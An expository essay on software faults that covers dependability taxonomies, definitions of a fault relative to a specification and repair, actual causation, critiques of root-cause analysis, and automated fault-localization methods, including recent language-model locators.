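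Related faults usually cause similar errors and independent faults usually cause distinct ones, but there are exceptions both ways. For example, two teams working separately could both forget the case in which all three inputs are equal. Finding the same wrong answer in two versions is therefore some evidence of a common cause, but not proof.

### Four viewpoints on failures

Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by what reaches the user, regardless of the fault that caused them. One viewpoint, called domain, concerns what is wrong with the service. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. If both content and timing are wrong, the failure is either a halt, in which the user no longer sees any activity, or an erratic failure, in which the system keeps delivering something that makes no sense.

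By detectability, a failure is signaled if the system warns the user and unsignaled if it doesn't. The mechanism that gives the warnings can fail too, by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm. (The 2001 report had "controllability" in place of detectability, and called content failures "value failures".)

Failures can be classified by consistency only when a system has at least two users. If the bank's computer sends the same wrong balance to every branch, the failure is consistent. If it sends 500 euros to one branch and the correct 50 to another, the failure is inconsistent, or Byzantine, and the two branches may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

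The fourth viewpoint is the severity of a failure's consequences, which ranges from minor to catastrophic. A failure is minor if the harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is many times greater. The levels in between depend on the application. Designers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. They may judge severity by the length of an outage, the danger to human life, the kind of information disclosed or the extent of the damage to data.

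### The wrong result without a warning

A program that prints a wrong median and continues without any warning has an unsignaled content failure. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of software defects, has a category for failures in which the system returns a result but the value or the rule behind it is wrong. Its example is a salary calculation that applies the wrong allowance. The employee's payslip still shows a total, and nothing on it indicates an error.

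This kind of failure is hard for a user to notice because the wrong result looks like a right one. Someone whose screen freezes knows they have no answer and can look for one elsewhere, but an employee with a wrong payslip may spend the money, and the payroll office may use the same total to work out a tax bill. The failure is also hard to investigate, because no error message records when the trouble started and the first complaint may come from somebody several steps away from the calculation.

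Designers can try to turn such failures into less harmful ones. A fail-controlled system fails only in ways that its specification allows, and only to an acceptable extent. A fail-halt system, for example, stops instead of delivering a wrong result, but only if it can detect that the result is wrong. Checking a median against its three inputs takes little computation, but checking a salary may require repeating almost the whole calculation. For some systems, nobody can state exactly what a correct result would be. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) notes that it is sometimes impossible to determine the exact limits of correct behaviour for complex robots.

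It is unclear how common these failures are in many fields. Prokop (*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, 2024) found very little literature on software errors even in real-time aircraft and spacecraft systems, where the stakes are high.

### Where the scheme helps and where it blurs

The classification is probably most useful before anything goes wrong. Designers can't list every fault a system will meet, but they can go through the classes and state which ones it must handle. *Threats to dependability* shows how a fault's class suggests a defence. An extra battery covers short power cuts, retrying often gets past a temporary network problem, and a permanent fault needs a spare component. Designers can also use the classes to find gaps in a plan, such as a retry that can't succeed because the network has split in two.

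Which faults deserve priority depends on the kind of system. In conference slides from 2004, Avizienis and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of nonmalicious failures in computer systems such as back-end servers to development faults, and about 20 per cent to human-made interaction faults. In larger controlled systems, such as commercial airplanes and the telephone network, they attribute 15 to 20 per cent to development faults and 40 to 50 per cent to human-made interaction faults. The figures are old, but they suggest that better testing alone would have prevented a much smaller share of failures in the airplanes than in the servers.

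Specialists have continued to draw on the 2004 paper. When a colleague asked in 2015 whether it was still useful, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin said yes. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Ladkin (2015) named the vocabulary of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, as the alternative, but he evidently doubted that it was an improvement. In *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro (2026) used the paper's chain from fault to error to failure when classifying failures of programs that run on a blockchain. The chain helped them record each failure's root cause separately from what an observer sees, but they sorted the failures by their own five dimensions, not the four viewpoints. They found that existing catalogues listed vulnerabilities and attacks but largely disregarded failures. They argue that one can't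 simply derive a list of failures from a list of vulnerabilities, because one vulnerability can lead to different failures and one failure can have several root causes.

Some boundaries between the numbered classes are not clear-cut. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as development, but they class an administrator's wrong setting during an update to a live server as an operational fault. They state that objective doesn't apply to natural faults, yet they include natural faults among the nonmalicious ones. *Dependable and secure computing*, another set of Pisa slides, leaves natural faults out of the nonmalicious group without comment.

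The choice of system boundary causes a larger problem. The 2004 definitions allow an investigator to count the bank's clerks as part of the system. A clerk's slip is then an internal, human-made fault that arises during use, and none of the 31 classes fits that combination.

Even the proportions in the 2004 slides depend on how far back the investigator traces the causes. According to a footnote, closer analysis can often trace human-made interaction faults to development faults. For example, an operator may press the wrong button because the control panel was designed with two identical buttons side by side.

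## Who decides what the fault is

An investigator who traces an operator's slip to two identical buttons could then ask why a designer drew them that way, and why nobody objected. In their 2001 report, Avižienis and colleagues admit that sorting faults by cause invites further questions, such as why programmers make mistakes or why integrated circuits fail. They reply that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion", which is why their definition includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized". They add that the cause may vary with the chosen viewpoint, so a maintenance engineer, a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist may each stop at a different one.

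The cash machine in the sunny wall overheats and pays out too much. The bank's technician finds that the fan moves too little air, fits a larger one and records the small fan as the fault. A developer at the manufacturer sees from the technician's report that the fan met its specification. For her, the fault is the specification's assumption that the air would never be warmer than 30 degrees, and she raises that limit for the next model. A manager at the bank asks why the machine was put in a south-facing wall and learns that the people who choose the sites never see the technical documents. For him, the fault is the procedure for choosing sites.

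All three may be right, because a larger fan, a better specification or a shadier wall would each have prevented the wrong payout. Each of them stopped looking once they found a cause they could change, since the technician can't rewrite the specification and the manager can't redesign the cooling.

The word "hypothesized" allows for causes that nobody has confirmed yet. If the technician had started by replacing the chip, the chip would have been a hypothesized fault until the next hot day. It seems sensible to read a fault as a real cause, and "adjudged" and "hypothesized" as reminders that people must rely on judgement to name it. Taken literally, the definition might make the chip the fault for as long as the technician believed it was, and then nobody could be wrong about a fault. Avižienis and colleagues almost certainly didn't mean this, because their 2004 paper describes investigators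 who find out only on later examination that several faults led to a failure.

### The argument for a single fault

People who ask for "the" fault often seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. Every failure has a cause.
2. The cause has one location.
3. Repairing that location removes the failure.
4. So that location is the fault.

Every failure presumably has a cause, but people may disagree about whether a failure occurred. The manufacturer could tell the bank that nobody had promised cooling in direct sun, and they would have to settle that before looking for a cause.

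The claim that the cause has one location is hard to apply to specification faults. Suppose the specification for a payroll program never mentions employees who leave in the middle of a month. The programmers build exactly what it describes, and the program pays a full month's salary to someone who left on the 10th. A search for the line of code that departs from the specification would find nothing, because the fault, if it has a location at all, is in what the specification leaves out.

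Coexisting faults cause a different problem, because the fault then has too many possible locations. Suppose the cash machine that paid out 300 euros because of a wrong balance was also meant to compare each balance with the previous day's, but someone had switched that check off. Either correcting the balance or switching the check back on would have prevented the payout.

Repairing a fault doesn't always remove the failure. If someone adds the missing paragraph to the payroll specification, salaries stay the same until a programmer also changes the program. Similarly, if a redundant system has three identical copies of `mid()` vote on the answer, repairing line 7 in only one copy doesn't change the result, because the other two outvote it.

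Even when a repair does remove the failure, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a repair somewhere else might have worked just as well.

### A fault relative to a specification and a repair

*Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) quotes a complaint that nobody has a particular definition of a software fault. It also notes that people usually talk about faults and correctness without mentioning a specification, as if a program could be faulty without one.

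Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, use a definition that refers to both a specification and a repair. Mili had introduced it in 2014 with Marcelo Frias and Ali Jaoua. It starts from a program's competence domain, which is the set of inputs for which the program does what the specification requires. A new version of a program is strictly more correct than the old one if its competence domain contains all of the old one's inputs and at least one more. In symbols, for an old version p and a new version p′, this means CD(p) ⊂ CD(p′). A part of a program is a fault if replacing it with something else would make the program strictly more correct. (This version of the definition is for deterministic programs, which always give the same result for the same input.)

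The competence domain of `mid()` is every input except those where `y < x < z`. Replacing `y` with `x` on line 7 adds those inputs to the domain and removes none, so line 7 is a fault.

The definition gives a less obvious answer for another short program that Diallo and colleagues discuss. The specification asks for the sum of the numbers `a[1]` to `a[N]` in a list that starts at `a[0]`:

```
set total to 0
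set i to 0
while i is below N:
    add a[i] to total
    add 1 to i
```

This program adds up `a[0]` to `a[N-1]` instead. For the list 5, 1, 2, 4, where `N` is 3, it returns 8, but the correct sum is 7. It gives the right answer only if the first and last numbers in the list are equal.

A programmer could repair the program by starting `i` at 1 and continuing while `i` is below `N+1`, or by leaving the loop limits alone and adding `a[i+1]` each time instead of `a[i]`. Diallo and colleagues therefore count two faults, one in the pair of loop limits and one in the addition. Once the programmer repairs either one, the other is no longer a fault, even though its code hasn't changed. Making both repairs would make the program wrong again. They give the original program a fault density of 2, because it contains two faults, and a fault depth of 1, because one repair is enough.

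The starting value of `i`, 0, is not a fault on its own. If the programmer changed only that value, the program would fail for lists such as 4, 1, 2, 4, which it now handles correctly. Calling the 0 the bug is therefore wrong under this definition, although many programmers would probably do so.

A third repair, which Diallo and colleagues don't mention, is to set `total` to `a[N] - a[0]` at the start instead of 0. This gives the right sum for every list, so by the same definition the first line is a fault too, although hardly anyone would want to repair the program that way. Even with an exact definition, someone has to judge which replacements are reasonable.

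Someone also has to choose the specification. The payroll program has a fault relative to a corrected specification, but not relative to the original, which didn't cover people who leave.

Diallo and colleagues also experimented with a program that writes a number as the difference of two squares. They changed a plus or minus sign in three places, then used a tool to produce 48 variants of the result, each with one arithmetic operator replaced. None of the variants was correct, but two were strictly more correct than the program they came from, at least on the test data. Two more rounds of replacements turned one of these back into the original program. None of the other's 48 variants was an improvement. A programmer who accepted only fully correct programs would have rejected every variant in the first round. Diallo and colleagues conclude that a repaired program should be compared with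 the old program rather than with a fully correct one, because programmers usually don't know whether the fault they just removed was the last.

### The but-for test and actual causation

Relative correctness concerns a program's text and all its possible inputs, but an investigator often wants to know only what caused one particular failure. The usual method is the but-for test, under which an event caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

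The wrong letter on line 7 passes this test for the input (2,1,3), because without it a single copy of `mid()` would have printed 2. Researchers who study AI agents use much the same test to look for a decisive error, a mistaken step whose correction would turn a failed run into a success.

The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. By this test, neither match is a cause, because the forest would have burned without it. Someone using the test can say that the forest burned because at least one person dropped a match, but can't blame either arsonist individually.

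Halpern and Pearl try to solve this by testing for dependence under altered circumstances. They describe a situation with a model, which consists of variables and of equations that determine how some variables depend on others. An investigator can set a variable by hand, ignoring its own equation, and calculate what follows. Their preliminary definition, which they say is very close to the final one, has three conditions for an event to be an actual cause of an outcome:

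1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The investigator can divide the model's variables into a group Z, which includes the event, and a group W, and can choose values for W such that:
   - with W at those values, changing the event would prevent the outcome;
   - with the event as it was, the outcome still happens if any or all of the variables in W take those values, even if the investigator also holds other variables in Z at their actual values.
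3. No smaller part of the event would meet these conditions. (Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.)

To test match 1, the investigator puts match 2 in W and supposes that nobody dropped it. The forest then burns if match 1 is dropped and survives if it isn't, so match 1 is a cause. Match 2 is a cause for the same reason.

Without the second part of condition 2, the definition would count too many events as causes. Suppose that fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have done so. Most people would call only fire A the cause, although the house would have burned anyway. If fire A had never started, whether the house burned would have depended on fire B, so fire B seems to qualify as a cause too. But if the model has a variable for whether fire B itself burned the house, the investigator can hold it at its actual value, "no". The house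 then survives in the imagined case without fire A, so fire B fails condition 2.

The three copies of `mid()` can be treated like the matches. No single copy's fault passes the but-for test. But repairing one copy would change the result of the vote if another copy were also correct, so each copy's fault is an actual cause. If all three copies come from one master file, and the model has a variable for that file, the ordinary but-for test is enough to show that the wrong letter in the file caused the wrong answer.

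What counts as a cause depends on the variables in the model. Halpern and Pearl accept this. In their example, oxygen can't be a cause in a model of a fire that has no variable for it, though someone who studies fires on Mount Everest might well want to include one. In their view, people who disagree about a cause can debate which model better represents the situation, and this is the right debate to have. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that judgements of actual causation are subjective. Only the bank manager's model has a variable for the choice of wall, so that choice can't be a cause in the technician's model.

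The definition of actual causation is also still in dispute. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern and Pearl have revised it several times. The paper compares twelve formal definitions.

Even a better definition of causation wouldn't be enough to identify the fault. The user's input of 2, 1 and 3 was also an actual cause of the wrong median, since `mid()` would have been right if the user had typed 5, 3 and 4. Nobody would call the input a fault, because the program is supposed to handle it. An investigator can use actual causation to find what made a difference, but needs a specification to tell which of those things was wrong.

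### Whether practitioners agree

If so much depends on judgement, programmers might disagree about where a bug is. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, tested this with 27 real bugs from `find` and `grep`, two widely used search programs with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. They invited 89 software engineers, of whom 12 (one researcher and eleven professionals from six countries) finished the experiment. For each bug, participants received a short report, the source code and a test that failed because of the bug. They had to identify the faulty statements, explain how the bug caused the failure and write a patch. The researchers suggested spending about 45 minutes on each bug.

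The participants agreed surprisingly well about the causes. For most of the bugs, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same location as relevant. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same explanation, and the others were less confident in theirs. But the explanations rarely pointed to a single line. A typical one referred to ten statements, usually in three or four regions of the code that were mostly in different functions or files.

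They agreed much less about repairs. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant found a correct repair that differed in concept from the original developer's. One such bug affected a `find` option that should list files younger than a given number of days when the user puts a minus sign before the number. The program called a function that read the sign and moved a pointer past it. When the program called the function again, the pointer was already past the sign, so `find` listed files exactly that many days old instead. Some participants moved the pointer back after the first call, and others gave the first call a copy of the pointer. The original developer had added statements to save the pointer and restore it later, without changing any existing statements.

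Researchers who evaluate debugging tools often assume that the statements changed in the original patch are the faulty ones, which is close to the argument for a single fault. The `find` patch doesn't fit this assumption, because it changed no existing statement. Many of the participants' own patches don't fit it either, since only 200 of the 290 changed a statement in the agreed explanation of the bug.

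Many of the patches were also wrong. Although 282 passed the test that had failed before, only 182 passed the researchers' code review. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked, 22 only partly fixed the bug, 19 treated the symptom, and 7 changed something they shouldn't have, such as a third-party library. By Diallo and colleagues' definition, the 60 patches that broke something did not remove a fault, because the patched program mishandled inputs that the original had handled correctly.

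Böhme and colleagues conclude that explaining a bug is "no subjective endeavor". Their evidence supports this for bugs like these, but the sample was small, with twelve people and two programs, and the researchers themselves decided which explanations were essentially the same. They don't claim that the results apply to large distributed systems or to bugs that are hard to reproduce.

The design also removed most of the reasons for disagreement. Every participant had the same program, the same failing test and the same description of correct behaviour. The questionnaire asked for the code regions that explained the root cause, so nobody could reasonably answer that the specification was wrong or that the project had too few testers. The technician, the developer and the manager might agree just as well if someone gave them the circuit diagram and asked which component was too small.

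### The objection to root causes

Some safety specialists think investigators shouldn't look for a root cause at all. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a short treatise by a physician at the University of Chicago, discusses systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation. Its seventh point is that "Post-accident attribution to a 'root cause' is fundamentally wrong". Cook argues that an accident in such a system needs several faults. Each is necessary, but they are sufficient only together, so no single one can be the cause. In his view, people name a root cause because of a social and cultural need to blame someone or something, not because they understand the failure technically.

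*Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about outages in software services, takes up Cook's argument and offers more ordinary reasons why teams settle on one cause. Engineers may feel uncomfortable talking about mistakes and want the investigation to end. A complicated failure is also hard to keep in mind, and hindsight makes the cause look simpler than it was.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a related criticism. She calls for a less subjective understanding of accidents that goes beyond blame and includes social and organisational factors. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has sections on the subjectivity of choosing which events belong to the chain that led to an accident and which conditions link them. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides on her method of accident analysis, warns of "root cause seduction",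 in which believing in a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They usually choose an operator's error or a technical failure. Operator error is easy to choose because an operator is almost always involved somewhere in the events before an accident. Investigators then repair the symptoms but not the process that produced them, and the same accident happens again.

The objection convincingly counters the idea that a cause is special merely because the investigation stopped there. The bank's technician could stop at the fan and report it as the root cause, and the bank could keep installing machines in sunny walls.

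But Cook's claim that each cause is necessary is too strong as a general rule, since neither arsonist's match was necessary for the forest to burn. Where each cause is necessary, each passes the but-for test, so removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. The repairer can therefore choose which cause to remove, and it doesn't have to be the root cause.

The repairer has to choose which contributing factors to address, because nobody can change everything at once and a technician needs to know which parts to bring. The choice can depend on cost, speed and how many other failures a repair would prevent. It doesn't have to be final. Avižienis and colleagues note in the 2001 report that maintainers usually deal with design faults in stages, first isolating the fault with a workaround or patch and removing it later. Their definition of preventive maintenance also includes removing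 design faults that have already led to errors in similar systems.

The bank could put up an awning this week, for example, and fit a larger fan next month. If it owns only one such machine, it might reasonably stop there. But if it has 200 and is about to order more, the 30-degree assumption and the way it chooses sites probably matter more than any one fan.

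## How faults are located in programs

The 2004 taxonomy's index of definitions has an entry for diagnosis but none for localization, although people sometimes credit the taxonomy with the term "fault localization". Diagnosis is also broader than localization, since Avižienis and colleagues' 2001 report defines fault diagnosis as the step that identifies and records the causes of errors "in terms of both location and type".

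A technician who knows which bit in a memory chip is wrong also needs to know the type of fault to fix it. If a cosmic ray flipped the bit, the computer only has to write the correct value again, but if the chip is worn out, somebody has to replace it.

Diagnosis appears twice in the scheme. In a running system, it is the first step of fault handling, which stops a located fault from becoming active again. The system then cuts off the faulty component, switches to a spare or divides the work among the other components, and updates its records. During development, diagnosis comes between verification and correction. A test shows that the program lacks some required property, a programmer diagnoses and corrects the fault, and the tests run again to check whether the correction has broken something else.

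The term "fault localization" comes from research on debugging. Jones and colleagues used it in the title of their 2002 paper on colouring the lines of a program according to test results. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) divide debugging into identifying the statements responsible for a failure (fault localization), working out the root cause (fault understanding), and fault correction. Localization would point to line 7 of `mid()`, the median program, but would not explain whether someone typed the wrong letter by accident or as sabotage.

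The two fields overlap. In *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009) take their definitions of failure, error and fault from Avizienis and colleagues' 2004 paper. They also call their method a diagnosis technique, although it only ranks places in the code.

### Scoring lines by their tests

A program spectrum records which parts of a program were active during a run. Spectrum-based localization compares the spectra of passing and failing tests. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it and passing tests mostly don't.

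There are many formulas for turning this idea into a score. Tarantula, the technique that Jones and Harrold evaluated, uses one of them. Another is the Ochiai coefficient, which Abreu and colleagues borrowed from biology. For a line s:

```
Tarantula(s) = (failed(s) / F) / (failed(s) / F + passed(s) / P)

Ochiai(s)    = failed(s) / √(F × (failed(s) + passed(s)))
```

Here `failed(s)` and `passed(s)` are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line, and F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests.

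Jones and Harrold run `mid()` on six inputs: (3,3,5), (1,2,3), (3,2,1), (5,5,5), (5,3,4) and (2,1,3). Only the last one fails, so F is 1 and P is 5. The failing test executes line 7, and so does one passing test, (3,3,5). The Tarantula score of line 7 is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/5), or 0.83, and its Ochiai score is 1 / √2, or 0.71. The other lines score as follows:

| Line | Passing tests that execute it | Failing tests that execute it | Tarantula | Ochiai |
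|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the fault) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 6 (the condition that guards line 7) | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 13 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 and 8 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A programmer who reads the lines from the highest score to the lowest finds the fault immediately. But the scores are not probabilities. Tarantula gives line 1 a score of 0.50 because every test executes it, and would give it the same score in a program with a thousand lines.

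The two formulas always rank lines in the same order when only one test fails, but they can disagree when several fail. Suppose 10 tests fail and 90 pass. One line runs in a single failing test and no passing ones, and another runs in all 10 failing tests and 10 passing ones. Tarantula gives the first line 1.00 and the second 0.90, while Ochiai gives them 0.32 and 0.71. If the program has a single fault, Ochiai's order is better, because the first line can't explain the other nine failures. Abreu and colleagues attribute Ochiai's better results to its greater sensitivity to failed runs. Failed runs are stronger evidence than passing ones because a failure always involves a fault, while faulty code often runs without causing a failure.

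### A passing test that executes the fault

The test with (3,3,5) executes line 7 and passes, which lowers the line's score because a passing test is evidence that the line is harmless. Without this test, no passing test would execute line 7, and its score would rise to 1.00 with either formula.

Some simpler methods fail when there is such a test. One that Jones and Harrold describe takes the lines that the failing test executes and removes every line that any passing test executes. It leaves only line 7 if (3,3,5) is excluded, but no lines if all six tests are used. In Tarantula, including (3,3,5) lowers the score of line 7, but the line still ranks first.

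The passing test (5,3,4), by contrast, helps because it executes the condition on line 6 but not line 7. Without it, both lines would score 0.80 under Tarantula's formula, and the programmer would have to read both. Extra passing tests can therefore make a fault easier or harder to locate, depending on which lines they execute.

An error can also arise during a test and disappear before the test ends. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts fractions but swaps only their numerators. For the list 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, the first swap produces an error, but later swaps cancel it and the list ends up correctly sorted. The test therefore passes, which makes the faulty code look less suspicious.

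Abreu and colleagues tested the approach on 162 faulty versions of eight C programs. On average, a programmer could ignore more than 80 per cent of the blocks of code, even with only a few test runs and crude error detection. In a program with 10,000 blocks, that could still leave up to 2,000 to inspect.

### Other ways to search

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser proposed around 1980, starts from a variable with a wrong value at some point in the program and collects the statements that could have affected that value. The slice for `m` on line 13 of `mid()` includes almost the whole program. Dynamic slicing considers only one run, so its slice is smaller. With the input (2,1,3), only lines 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 affected the final value of `m`. The slice excludes line 2 because line 7 overwrote the value line 2 had set.

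Andreas Zeller's delta debugging narrows down the difference between something that works and something that fails. Suppose a program passed a test yesterday but fails it today, after eight changes. The method applies four of the changes to yesterday's version and repeats the test. If the test fails, the search continues among those four. If it passes, the method tries the other four, and if neither half causes the failure on its own, it tries other combinations. The same procedure can shorten a long input that crashes a program. Some related techniques compare the memory of a passing run with that of a failing one.

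The difference that delta debugging finds may not be the fault. If the programmer changed `check()`, which calls `mid()`, to also display the median, delta debugging would correctly identify the new display code as the change that made the failure appear, but the fault would still be on line 7.

Mutation-based localization makes many small changes, called mutants, to the program and reruns the tests after each one. A statement is suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests but not the passing ones. In `mid()`, replacing `y` with `x` on line 7 would make the failing test pass without affecting the others. This is much stronger evidence that line 7 is faulty than the fact that the failing test executed it. However, the method takes a lot of computation. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), Pearson, Campos and colleagues needed more than 100,000 hours of processor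 time to apply such methods to 3,390 faults.

Algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro introduced in the early 1980s, goes through the procedure calls in a failed run and has the programmer judge whether each one returned the right result. If a procedure returned a wrong result but every procedure it called returned a right one, the fault is in that procedure. For example, when `check()` prints "not positive" for (2,−1,3), the programmer reports that −1, the result of `mid()`, is not the correct median. Since `mid()` calls no other procedure, the fault must be inside it, but the method does not identify which line is wrong.

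Raymond Reiter's model-based diagnosis, from 1987, is more general and applies to hardware as well as software. It uses a logical description of how each component should behave and looks for components whose failure would explain the observations. A set of components is a diagnosis if the observations are consistent with the description when those components are assumed faulty and all the others working, and if no smaller part of the set is enough.

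For example, one component doubles a number and passes the result to another, which adds 3. For an input of 5, the output should be 13, but it is 14. There are two diagnoses, because a fault in either component alone could explain the error. The set containing both is not a diagnosis, because one faulty component is enough to explain it. If an engineer then measures the value between the components and finds the correct 10, the adder is the only remaining diagnosis. The method therefore also helps engineers decide what to measure next.

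These methods need different information from the investigator:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based localization | failing tests, usually some passing ones, and a record of what each executes | a ranked list of places |
| Program slicing | a variable with a wrong value, and the program's dependences | a set of statements |
| Delta debugging | a working version, input or run to compare with the failing one, and an automatic test | a difference that causes the failure |
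| Mutation-based localization | tests, and time to run them again and again | a ranked list of places |
| Algorithmic debugging | an oracle, meaning someone or something that knows the right result of each call | a faulty procedure |
| Model-based diagnosis | a model of correct behaviour | one or more sets of components |

Spectrum-based methods are popular with researchers partly because they use tests, which programmers often already have. A model is harder to get. The program's text describes what each part does, but that text contains the fault, so somebody has to write a separate description of what each part should do.

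### Whether the tools help programmers

Researchers usually judge these methods by how near the top of the list they put the faulty statement. This assumes that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault on reaching it. That is doubtful for line 7 of `mid()`. Its instruction, "set m to y", is identical to the correct one on line 5, so nobody could tell from the statement alone that it was wrong.

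Parnin and Orso tested the assumption with graduate students in software engineering, 24 in the main experiment and 10 in a follow-up. Participants had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. The first, in a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines, made a square block rise when the player tried to rotate it. The second, in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines for reading XML documents, caused an error about mismatched tags when the tags did match. In the main experiment, half the groups' tasks came with a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, and the other half came with only an ordinary debugger.

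On Tetris, participants took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, they took 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten participants who solved both bugs, those with the list were significantly faster on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28). But this comparison is weak because the group was small and Parnin and Orso selected it by performance in the same experiment.

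In the follow-up, Parnin and Orso gave one group the original lists and the other group lists with the faulty statement moved, from position 7 down to 35 for Tetris and from 83 up to 16 for NanoXML. The second group was slower on Tetris, as expected, but also on NanoXML, where it had the better list. These differences weren't significant either. With only ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't prove that rank is unimportant.

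Click records show that participants didn't read down the list in order. In 37 per cent of their moves they jumped more than one position, often to look for statements that fitted a guess about the cause. Ten participants in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement, but only one stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. In the follow-up, four people whose Tetris fault was far down the list still found it by starting from a higher-ranked statement in the same function.

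The list may also have helped participants remove the fault instead of working around it. A wrong setting for the number of ways a square can face caused the Tetris failure. Several participants without the list left that setting alone and changed the rotation code, which stopped the failure but didn't remove the fault. None of those who used the list to fix the bug did this.

Other kinds of tool have also had mixed results. Parnin and Orso report that Weiser and a colleague found no benefit from slicing when programmers debugged a 100-line program. In a second experiment, programmers given a paper printout of a narrower kind of slice found some of the bugs in a 25-line program faster. The strongest result they cite is for Whyline, which lets a user click on something on the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a 150,000-line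 program, those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using a traditional debugger. Being able to keep asking about causes may be more useful to programmers than a list of places in the code.

### Artificial faults and real ones

Researchers who compare methods on thousands of faults have mostly made the faults themselves, often by changing a single operator in a correct program. Pearson and colleagues checked whether the results also hold for faults that programmers introduced by accident. They compared seven methods on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from open-source Java programs, and tested ten claims from earlier papers that one method outperformed another.

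Seven of the ten claims held up on the artificial faults, though mostly with negligible differences. None held up on the real faults, where four comparisons gave the opposite result and the other six showed no significant difference.

They measured performance mainly with the EXAM score, the fraction of the program's statements that a programmer reading down the list would examine before finding the fault. Lower is better. These are the average scores for four of the methods:

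| Method | Kind | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | mutation-based | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Ochiai | spectrum-based | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Tarantula | spectrum-based | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | mutation-based | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Mutation-based methods have an unfair advantage on artificial faults. If a researcher creates a fault by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, the method is likely to change it back, and all the tests then pass. Hardly any real faults can be fixed by one such change. The wrong letter in `mid()` can, so the example probably makes mutation-based localization look better than it is.

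The average also doesn't show that Metallaxis usually ranked real faults slightly better than the other methods did but ranked some extremely badly. About 10 per cent of the real faults involve statements that the tool can't change, and it puts these faults at the bottom of its list.

The choice between Tarantula and Ochiai matters little. Ochiai did better on 66 of the real faults, worse on 12 and equally well on 232, and the average difference was not significant. Most of the variation in the scores arose because some faults are much easier to locate than others. Even a good average score can mean reading a lot of code, since a score of 0.04 corresponds to 400 statements in a program of 10,000.

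### Language models as locators

The methods above ignore the meaning of names and comments in a program. A language model can use that meaning, and can also start from a user's description of the problem when there is no failing test. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), a study of automatic repair, describes several ways to locate faults with a language model. LocAgent turns the program into a graph of connected parts and has an agent search it. AutoFL lets a model call tools that read files and methods. FlexFL combines a model's reasoning with older techniques, including spectrum-based localization.

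Finding the right file is the easiest part. *RGFL* (2026) builds on Agentless, a system that included the right file among its top five suggestions for 93.6 per cent of bugs. But a file can have thousands of lines, and results are lower when the answer has to be more exact. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 looked for faults from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. In a trial of 50 bugs, the best setup let the model explore the code and made it reason in a more structured way. Its top five suggestions included at least one faulty place for 88.4 per cent of the bugs, but all the faulty places for only 72.1 per cent. Faults spread over several files were harder to find.

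*FLARE* (2026) compares five methods on 100 incorrect programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In each program, people had marked the first line with faulty logic. Asking a language model to point out suspicious lines ranked the marked line first in 51 programs. FLARE, the new method, did so in 67. FlexFL, which combines a language model with an older technique, did so in 38, so adding an older technique to a model doesn't necessarily help.

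These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the programs and the definitions of success differ. Some may also be higher than they would be on new bugs, because Defects4J is public and includes the repairs, so a model may have seen them during training. But models newer than Opus 4.5 would probably do better on the same test.

Language models are also used to find faults in microservices, which are applications made of many small services that call one another. Engineers call this root cause analysis. The answer is usually a service rather than a line of code, and the evidence is logs, measurements and records of requests. The fault is hard to locate because one faulty service can make several others misbehave, and the service that sets off the alarm may be several steps away from the faulty one.

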